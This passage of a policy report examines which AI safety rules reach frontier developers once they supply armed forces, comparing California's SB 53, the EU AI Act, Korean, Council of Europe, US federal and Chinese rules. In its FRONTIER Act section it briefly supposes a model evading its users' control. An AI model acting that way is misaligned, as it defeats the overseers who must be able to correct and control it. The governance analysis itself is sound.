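# Military Ties and AI Safety Rules: How Civil-Military Arrangements Decide Which Requirements Reach Frontier Developers

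## Safety norms, frontier developers and their military links

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies sell to households and businesses, and a growing number also supply armed forces. Legislatures, the companies and the armed forces have all written safety rules for AI, but the rules address different dangers and apply to different people. When a commercial model becomes a military tool, only some of these rules still bind the company that made it. Which ones do depends a good deal on how a country arranges relations between its technology companies and its military.

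### Frontier models and military links

Lawmakers and researchers define frontier models differently. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, defines them by capability, with no numerical threshold, and includes models for specialised fields. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 has the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, determine which systems are "covered frontier models", which their developers may then volunteer for government review before public release.

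Whether a safety rule tests for compute or capability affects which military models it covers. A company can count the operations needed to train a model, so it knows in advance whether SB 53 will cover it. But a small model that a contractor trains only to identify vehicles in drone footage would fall far below that law's threshold, whatever harm it might do. A capability test could cover such a model, but the World Internet Conference's study excludes military settings.

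A military link is any tie between a developer and armed forces or intelligence services: a contract, funding, part-ownership, shared research or a legal obligation to cooperate. The easiest to see are contracts, such as the agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and that all four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information. The ties have widened since. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, listed eight suppliers for its classified networks in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services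 and Oracle. The release describes all eight as frontier AI companies, although Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud computing.

### Three families of safety norm

Frontier-risk norms deal with severe dangers from the model itself, such as help with a biological weapon, a large-scale cyberattack or escape from human control. They require a developer to test for these dangers, guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to copy it), publish a safety policy and report incidents. Most began as voluntary commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published policies. Eleven of the policies covered weight security, nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

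California turned part of this practice into law. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. According to the National Law Review, the act's main provisions apply from 1 January 2026, and California is the first US state to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced models. The duty to publish and follow a framework is the example of a frontier-risk norm used here.

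Use restrictions limit what a customer may do with a model. Google adopted a well-known one in June 2018, when it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same statement, Google promised more work with the military in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. An armed force could therefore remain a customer for permitted uses.

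Military assurance rules are the armed forces' own requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment before they field a system. The main American example is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 version lists two central requirements: commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must have shown reliable performance under realistic conditions. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

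A military link can stop one family of safety norms from reaching a developer without affecting another. An armed force that refuses to accept any supplier's ban on weapons work still has strong reason to want the model's weights protected from foreign spies. It may also test a targeting system thoroughly without checking whether the underlying model could help a terrorist culture a pathogen.

### Between civilian and military technology

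For much of the twentieth century, the armed forces paid for technology that civilians later adopted. The Pentagon funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the US Air Force managed the programme that produced GPS. The armed forces wrote the specifications, paid for the tests and knew what the technology could do before any civilian company did.

AI technology now often moves from civilian developers to the military. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military applications as "unusually small" and points to weapon systems that rely on models from civilian research. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon official Emil Michael spoke of bringing in the capabilities of companies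 that had "invested hundreds of billions of dollars" in their models. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, the department wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for new military testing, so the department may have to rely heavily on the checks a developer ran before release.

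Governments manage frontier developers' military ties through state direction, purchase by contract or legal separation. Under state direction, government or party bodies can instruct a company on both its civilian and its military work. The best-known case is China's military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research. Because the same authorities oversee both kinds of work, a safety norm can spread quickly between them, and so can an instruction to set it aside.

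When the military buys from a company by contract, the company stays independent and can refuse. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) lists several reasons why American firms have refused. One is that some AI experts object to all military and surveillance work. The paper also argues, based on surveys and interviews with business leaders, that the way the Pentagon contracts is a significant deterrent. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a company objects on principle, unless the company gives its reasons.

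Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone surveillance footage, is the classic case of a developer refusing military work on ethical grounds. Google joined in September 2017. *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018), a post by the head of its cloud business, describes the work as a limited contract to identify objects in low-resolution video. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in April 2018. On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to The Intercept (2018), they planned to complete its 18-month term, which ran to March 2019, and did not promise to turn down other military AI work. On 7 June, Google published the principles that contained its weapons pledge. Greene's accompanying post conceded that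 the company "can not control all downstream uses of our technology".

Google's staff had won a pledge and the non-renewal of a contract. The pledge depended on pressure from inside the company, and Google removed it in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when that pressure had weakened. By spring 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon run its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees, and later around a thousand, signed a letter against the new deal, but management held firm. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's leverage and that Google had closed many of the internal channels people once used to organise.

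Legal separation means that lawmakers write rules for civilian AI, leave defence out of them and let the armed forces govern themselves. This division is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can have both civilian and military uses. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but the developer remains subject to the act.

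Real countries mix these arrangements. The United States buys by contract and exempts federal activity from parts of civilian law, but it can also put heavy pressure on a supplier. It did so in March 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. In China, where the state can direct companies, civilian safety work may still not cover the military. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent all contributed to the World Internet Conference report, which covers only non-military settings.

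### When a norm reaches a developer

Whether a safety norm reaches a developer turns on four questions.

SB 53 applies directly to developers by defining a class of companies that it covers. Directive 3000.09 is addressed to the Pentagon's own officials, so it applies to a company only if those officials write some part of it into a contract. When a main contractor passes that duty on to its suppliers, the practice is called flow-down.

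A safety rule may not apply when a developer's customer is military, because the law itself contains an exemption. The rule may also remain in law but lose its force because a contract term permits every lawful use.

Compliance can be hard to check for anyone other than the developer and its military customer. To obtain records on the July 2025 contracts, Biddle and his outlet had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. They described more than 400 pages in September 2026, fourteen months after the contracts were signed, and the government had heavily redacted many of them. California law gives outsiders more information. A developer may redact passages for national security reasons, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons permit and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects employees who assess safety risks when they take concerns to the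 state's Attorney General.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a breach, up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the framework duty begins, so bad publicity may hurt a large company more than the fine. Google paid no penalty for withdrawing its weapons pledge. Directive 3000.09 is internal policy rather than statute, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, so the department that must obey it can also rewrite it.

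### One model in three settings

Halden, a hypothetical Californian company, has revenue of $2 billion a year. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to the public. Its terms of service forbid any use in weapons. Later it tunes the model for the Pentagon, which runs the tuned version on a classified network.

As long as Halden sells only to the public, SB 53 applies in full. Halden must publish its safety framework and, when it releases the model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The weapons ban also works reasonably well, because Halden can watch for suspicious traffic on its own servers and close accounts. But outsiders cannot see how diligently it does this, and Halden can change its terms at any time. Directive 3000.09 does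 not yet apply because no one has put the model into a weapon.

The version of Halden's model tuned for the Pentagon is still a frontier model, because the original training run already exceeds California's threshold and further training only adds to the total. It is less clear whether Halden must publish a new report on it. That duty begins when a developer "deploys" a substantially modified model, and California does not count handing a model over mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. A prototype on trial at the Pentagon might therefore escape the reporting duty until regular use begins. The exclusion of lawful federal activity also narrows what Halden has to assess. Halden could leave out harm that soldiers might cause by using the model lawfully in an attack, but it would still have to consider the risk that a thief steals the weights and uses them to design a pathogen.

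Halden's weapons ban now depends on negotiation. If the company accepts an "any lawful use" clause, the ban no longer binds this customer, even though the public terms of service stay the same. Such a clause can also weaken frontier-risk norms. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that he reads Google's contract as obliging the company to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. The safeguard removed might be a filter that enforces a ban on weapons work, or one that a developer's published framework describes as protection against dangerous capabilities. If a federal contract required Halden to switch off a filter that SB 53 required it to keep, the contract would take precedence.

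Directive 3000.09 applies at this stage only if the Pentagon builds the tuned model into an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Many military uses do not meet that condition. Rosen notes that armed forces already use AI to support decisions and generate targets in systems that fall short of lethal autonomy. If officers use Halden's model to rank possible targets for a human planner, it may influence who dies without triggering the tests the directive requires for an autonomous weapon.

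The rules are the same on the classified network, but far fewer people can see what happens there. Halden must still report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it may never discover one on a system it does not operate. If its security-cleared engineers learn of one, the contract may forbid them to tell a state office, and the contract would again override the act. The quarterly summary that California requires does not fill this gap, because it covers only a developer's internal use of its models.

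Even if Halden had written a weapons ban into the contract, it would have difficulty checking compliance from outside the network. A Google researcher told Nolan that staff feared uses they could neither see nor verify. Developers may keep some access. Rosen cites reports that OpenAI negotiated cloud-only deployment and a place for its own cleared engineers inside the Pentagon, which could let the company see some of how its models are used, though the public has not seen the full terms. Directive 3000.09, however, still applies in full when the model moves to a classified network. If the model is part of an autonomous weapon, Pentagon officials must test the whole system under realistic conditions before fielding it. Halden might supply technical data or staff for those tests if its contract calls for them, but otherwise it may never learn the results.

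## How AI laws exempt military and national security use

Halden, the hypothetical Californian company, kept most of its duties under SB 53 after the Pentagon became a customer, because California's legislators wrote only narrow exceptions into the act. Other legislatures and treaty negotiators have left military AI out of their rules altogether. An exemption's effect on a developer depends on what it applies to.

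An exemption for military use lifts the law only while someone uses AI for a military purpose, so the law still applies when a hospital uses the same software. An exemption for a system covers a finished product, such as a program that sorts satellite images, but may leave the model inside it under the law. An exemption for a model means its developer no longer has to test it or secure its weights under that law, whatever product the model goes into. An exemption for a company would cover everything a defence supplier makes, including its consumer products, but none of the laws compared here exempts a company merely because it supplies an army.

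Whether a military sale exempts a developer from a duty depends on whether the exemption covers the same thing as the duty, which may be a model, a system or a particular use, and on whether the purpose of the sale meets the exemption's test. A later change of use may bring the duty back. If a duty applies to a model but the exemption mentions only systems, as in the EU's law, the exemption may not help the developer even when the customer's purpose is military.

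### The European Union's exclusion of military systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans certain practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. Article 2(3) contains the military exclusion. According to *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the article as amended in July 2026, the act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, did not change this central sentence of the exclusion.

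The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to particular instances of supply or use, so the act can apply to a system in one setting and not in another. The exclusion holds "with or without modification", so it applies whether an army retrains a system or uses it as delivered. It also holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor running the system for a defence ministry as well as the ministry itself. A further sentence covers systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU. If an American company runs such a system in Virginia and sends the output to a European military headquarters, the act does not apply as long as the headquarters uses that output only for defence.

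"Exclusively" is harder to interpret because it could describe a single sale or the whole life of a system. If an army and a hospital both buy a program, the army's use is exclusively military even though the program's overall purpose is not. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the paragraph of the act's preamble that explains the exclusion. Recitals do not bind courts, but judges use them to interpret the articles. This one answers the question by addressing four situations.

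| Situation | Does the act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No | No one, under this act |
| Someone later uses that system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | Yes, for the new use | The body that uses it for the new purpose, unless the system already complies |
| A company sells one system for military and civilian purposes | Yes, but the armed forces' own use stays outside | The provider |
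| An armed force uses a system sold for civilian purposes | Not to the military use | The provider, for its civilian sales |

When a military system is put to civilian use, the new user rather than the developer must make sure that it meets the act's requirements. A police force that borrowed an army's program for analysing drone footage would have this duty. If the developer had sold the program only for military use, it would have had no reason under the act to prepare the documents the police need. A developer that markets one product to both military and civilian customers must prepare those documents from the start.

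The border between military and other purposes is not always clear. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) said an early draft of the act left unclear whether the exemption covered systems that private companies built on their own initiative to sell to armies, and whether it covered activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The final exemption includes those companies' systems, because it covers supply for military purposes by any type of entity. The final text only partly answers the question about peacekeeping. Recital 24 refers to the EU treaty's chapter on common defence policy, which lists peacekeeping among the missions for which the EU may use military means. But the chapter also lists humanitarian and rescue tasks, while the recital treats "humanitarian purposes" as a use that brings a system back under the act. If soldiers used a targeting program to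 find flood victims, there would therefore be arguments both for and against applying the act.

National security raises a similar difficulty, because the act excludes it but recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security inside. If an intelligence service and a police force ran the same face-recognition program against the same suspect, only the police would have to comply. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, warned that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and raised the possibility that a future court ruling would bring the exclusion into line with earlier case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that EU law still applied when a state ordered telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. The court might take a similar view of an AI company acting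 on a government's orders, but the 2020 case concerned a different law with different wording.

### Duties on general-purpose models

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models. The exemption for scientific research in the same article refers to "AI systems or AI models", as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, and so does the exemption for testing and development before release. The wording matters because the act distinguishes models from systems. According to Recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

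Read literally, the act exempts the military product but not the model inside it. Legislators could have exempted military models too by using wording that appears a few lines later in the act, but they did not.

Governments could reply by citing the broader opening sentence of Article 2(3), under which the act "shall not, in any event, affect" member states' powers over national security. A defence ministry could argue that making its supplier give the European Commission details of a model built for intelligence agencies would affect those powers. It could add that the EU's founding treaty, which ranks above the act, leaves national security to the member states. This argument is weak if the public can also buy the model, because the duties arise from the civilian sale, but it is much stronger if the ministry is the only customer.

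### One European model with two customers

Mistral, a French developer, sells its models to the public and also has an agreement with France's armed forces ministry. Based on estimates of its training compute, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places the company below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high impact capabilities" that mark it as a systemic risk.

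Suppose Mistral trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's. The company sells access to the public, then fine-tunes a version for the ministry and delivers it as a tool that runs on the ministry's own servers and analyses intelligence reports.

The public release makes Mistral the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Mistral must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These obligations still apply after the ministry's purchase because the model is still on sale to civilians.

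The intelligence tool is a system that Mistral supplies exclusively for defence, so the act's bans do not apply to it. The requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight and record-keeping, do not apply either. If the ministry later lent the tool to the police for a major sporting event, the police would have to make sure that it complied with the act.

The tuned model inside the tool falls between these two positions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Mistral's duty to evaluate the base model and reduce its risks would extend to the ministry's version. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the ministry could still invoke the sentence on national security.

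Even if the duties legally extend that far, Mistral might be unable to carry out some of them. For example, it cannot guard weights on servers it does not run. Incident reporting also has a gap, because the act defines a serious incident as the malfunction of an AI system that leads to serious harm. If the ministry's tool caused a death, Mistral could argue that the tool was outside the act, so there was nothing to report, even if the fault lay in weights that its civilian customers also used.

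A model that Mistral trained from scratch for the ministry and sold to no one else would be a harder case. The act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", and a paid supply to a ministry arguably meets that description. Recital 97 adds that a provider who builds its own model into a system and supplies the system has also placed the model on the market. Under this wording, the duties probably still apply. To enforce them, the Commission would have to demand details of a secret military model, and the company's government could cite the EU treaty against the request. The Commission seems unlikely to begin enforcement with such a case.

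A defense ministry can also use a model without buying it. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so a ministry could download one and build its own military system around it. That use would fall outside the act, and Mistral might never learn of it. Mistral would have only the duties it already had under the act for releasing the model publicly.

### South Korea, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

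South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a narrower exemption than the EU's. In translation, it covers AI "developed and used only for national defence or national security purposes", and only where a presidential decree specifies it. Because both development and use have to be military, a Korean company that trained a model for the public and later adapted it for the army could not easily claim that it had developed the model only for defence. The Korean clause refers to AI in general, so the EU's distinction between models and systems does not arise in the same form. Because a decree is required, a developer also cannot exempt itself by declaring a military purpose.

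The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its defence clause is the broadest of those compared here: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The clause excludes defence as a whole subject rather than particular systems or uses, and it does not require that a system serve only defence purposes. Under a separate clause, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. A government can therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but the convention offers no such option for its army.

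The convention's broad defence clause may release armies from human rights safeguards, but it does not free developers from any norm on frontier risk. The convention binds states, which then decide how to regulate companies. Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI and find that it creates no duties directed at general-purpose models. Its text mentions neither loss of control over AI nor help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

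The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution creating an international scientific panel on AI confines the panel's work to the "non-military domain". The resolution imposes no duties on companies, so this limit affects only the evidence the panel can provide. The panel can assess whether a publicly sold chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, but it has no mandate to study how the same model performs when officers use it to choose targets. Governments that rely on the panel's reports will have to find evidence on military performance elsewhere. China's generative AI rules exclude military systems by covering only services offered to the public.

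### American state laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53 has only two narrow exceptions, one for lawful federal activity and one for cases where the act strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The word "strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both the act and the contract, so a contract that merely doesn't mention safety frameworks would create no conflict. But the Pentagon and the developer write the contract, so they can create a conflict that releases the developer, and outsiders may not be able to read the clause that creates it.

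New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers. Like California, these states have limited power over military AI, whatever their statutes contain. Under the US Constitution, a state may not regulate the federal government's own operations, and federal law overrides conflicting state law. None of the three states could forbid the Pentagon from using a model, but they can place general duties on the company that sells it, as long as they don't single out companies for dealing with the federal government.

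Congress has no such limit. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create national duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

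The bill contains no general exemption for defence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, covers all nine sections and lists none. But the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk, which would narrow a developer's risk assessments much as SB 53 does.

The bill deals with military secrecy mainly by changing who receives information. When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must normally publish a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments. If Halden deployed its tuned model on a classified network under an obligation of secrecy for national security, it could postpone publication until the model's first deployment without such an obligation. It would still have to send the report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security,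 no later than the secret deployment. If the model never left the classified network, the public might never see the report, but a civilian department would have it. The redaction rules resemble California's, except that Halden would also have to give the Under Secretary a full copy.

These arrangements could serve outsiders better than SB 53's contract exception. Trahan's summary lists no clause that lets a federal contract override the bill, and an agency cannot normally use a contract to waive a duty that Congress imposed. A Pentagon secrecy term that kept Halden from reporting to California would be much harder to enforce against a report to the Commerce Department.

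The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would cover fine-tuned versions unless it stated otherwise, so it could in principle affect a model adapted for the Pentagon. Because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, the secretary could not base an order on the dangers of a lawful military operation, but evidence that the model was evading its users' control could still justify one. Whether a commerce secretary would ever suspend a model that the armed forces were using is a political question that the bill's wording does little to answer.

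The bill is a long way from becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November, the bill had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

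The text may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original version would override closely related state laws, and Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. The rewritten version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns defence. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

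### Exemptions across twenty jurisdictions

The broadest survey of civilian rules for general-purpose AI is the August 2026 paper by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Britain, South Korea, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They chose places that host no frontier developer but influence how others use the technology. Five researchers read the original legal texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and recorded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. If a full search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

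The paper describes the EU's exclusion as the clearest example of a military carve-out and adds that "comparable carve-outs recur across the sample", but it gives no count. The study deliberately left out defence and national security instruments because states often keep such rules unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule. The remark is therefore an informed impression based on reading more than a hundred instruments, and it does not establish how many jurisdictions exempt military AI or how broad the exemptions are.

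Only 22% of the provisions recorded in the study are in binding law, which limits what a military exemption can remove. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Only South Korea, Brazil, Australia and the EU have any binding provision on assessing systemic risk, and only the EU and South Korea apply one to providers across the whole economy. Britain, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have no binding requirement for either model evaluation or systemic risk assessment. Developers there that sell to the armed forces are therefore exempted from few binding rules on frontier risk, since few apply to their civilian business.

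The study also helps explain why the argument over models and systems is mainly European. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere, Schwab and colleagues found it unclear whether many rules apply to training a model, operating a product or both. This uncertainty extends to exemptions. If a law does not distinguish the developer's model from the army's finished system, a court applying its defence exemption would have little guidance on whether the law still covered the developer.

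### Whether military AI should be exempt

In recital 24 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the EU's member governments explain why they exempted military and national security uses. For national security, they cite member states' sole responsibility for it and the operational needs of security services. For military AI, they add that international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for systems involved in lethal force.

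The argument that security is a national responsibility is about who may legislate. It is persuasive for the EU, whose members never gave it control of their security services, and it may also explain the Council of Europe's clause. But a national parliament can make rules for its own army, so military exemptions in national AI laws, such as South Korea's, need a different justification.

International law already governs whom soldiers may attack and requires many states to review new weapons before using them. But it does not require a developer to test whether a commercial model could help someone misuse pathogens, or to protect the model's weights from theft. International law is therefore a much better reason to exempt what armies do with AI than to exempt the models they buy. The literal reading of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which exempts the military system but keeps the duties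 on the model, fits this reasoning fairly well.

Secrecy is the most practical reason for these exemptions. A public report on a model's military uses could reveal what an army can and cannot do. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act addresses this with delayed publication, redaction and a full report to a civilian official. If this scheme works, secrecy justifies withholding some information from the public but does not require lawmakers to drop the duty to test. But the scheme also gives a civilian department a collection of military secrets that foreign spies would want.

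Critics also object that the gap between civilian and military AI has become small, a point that Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues stress. When an army and the public use versions of the same model, a flaw that soldiers discover may also be present in the civilian product. An exemption from incident reporting could leave that flaw known only to the defence ministry while the developer's other customers remained exposed to it. This objection is weaker for a system that an army builds from its own data for a single weapon, because its flaws may not exist in any civilian product.

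Defenders of exemptions can reply that armed forces have their own rules, but outsiders cannot assess that reply when the rules are unpublished, as Schwab and colleagues report they frequently are. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule is stricter than the civilian law it replaces, or whether it exists at all. Militaries can clearly disclose some of their rules, since the Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09 while keeping the details of particular weapons classified.

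## How China directs its AI companies on safety and on military work

Unpublished rules are a bigger problem in China, because the state can instruct a company without passing a law or signing a contract. Two groups of authorities direct Chinese AI developers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, works with a standards committee to decide what a model must do before the public may use it. Under the policy of military-civil fusion, the party and the purchasing offices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draw companies into military work. If the two groups coordinate, a safety requirement for a public chatbot can also apply when the same model is used in a command post, but if they work separately, the requirement may not apply on the PLA's own network.

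Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Civilian rules under that name control what a model may tell its users, especially about politics, and also set norms for frontier risks. These aims are different, so a company can pass a strict content test without checking its model for severe dangers.

### The 2023 rules for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads in writing and enforcing AI rules, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in China*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees ethical guidelines. China has no general AI law. Its regulators write narrow rules for one technology or risk at a time, a method that The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation.

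The main rule for chatbots and image generators is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other civilian bodies. Since 15 August 2023, providers have had to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services from producing content that incites subversion or separatism. They must also use lawfully sourced training data, protect personal information and take steps against discrimination. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

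Most of these duties concern content or consumer protection. None of the 24 articles requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, to secure the model's weights or to report a loss of control. The closest provision requires providers to act against users who break the law, for example by cutting off their access, and to report them. That could cover a user who sought help with a weapon, but only after the provider had noticed.

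Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. The article does not mention the armed forces, and unlike the EU's exclusion, it does not depend on a system's purpose. A Chinese developer that tuned a model for a PLA command network would have no obligations under the measures for that version, just as it would have none for a version tuned for a bank's internal use. The measures would still fully cover its public chatbot.

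### Filing and testing before release

Article 17 also requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before release. In practice, according to China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing's information controls, companies must file any model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

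A standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out much of the developer's work. The developer filters its training data and labels it by a prescribed method. It then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering each language and type of content that the service offers, and updates it at least monthly. The questions test for 31 risks. Some match international practice, but violations of core socialist values come first. In a set of sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write, advocacy of human rights appears as a possible threat to state power.

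The filing system gives the CAC power over a product's release. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the regulator may take down public services that have skipped filing. The companies also help write the tests they must pass. Ten of the 17 firms that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the standard.

China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended none and instead described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, but added government-sponsored ones and praised the state's work. One question to three models is weak evidence about content control in general. But the researchers reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside service, and its answer still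 matched the government's position. This suggests that developers train some political limits into the model weights, although OpenRouter can also pass requests to a developer's own servers.

Limits trained into a model's weights are present in every downloaded copy, including one that an army runs on a closed network, though the army could train them out with some effort. A filter on the developer's servers, or a team that watches for suspicious accounts, does not cover downloaded copies.

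### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Norms on frontier risks appear mainly in a separate series of documents by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it each September since. The framework sorts AI risks into classes and pairs them with technical and administrative countermeasures.

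Version 2.0 of the framework, dated 15 September 2025, refined the classes and introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the new version about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the party's long-standing concern with content. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published their analysis, pointed to a call for a national system of AI safety assessment and noted that the science of measuring such risks was still immature, in China as elsewhere.

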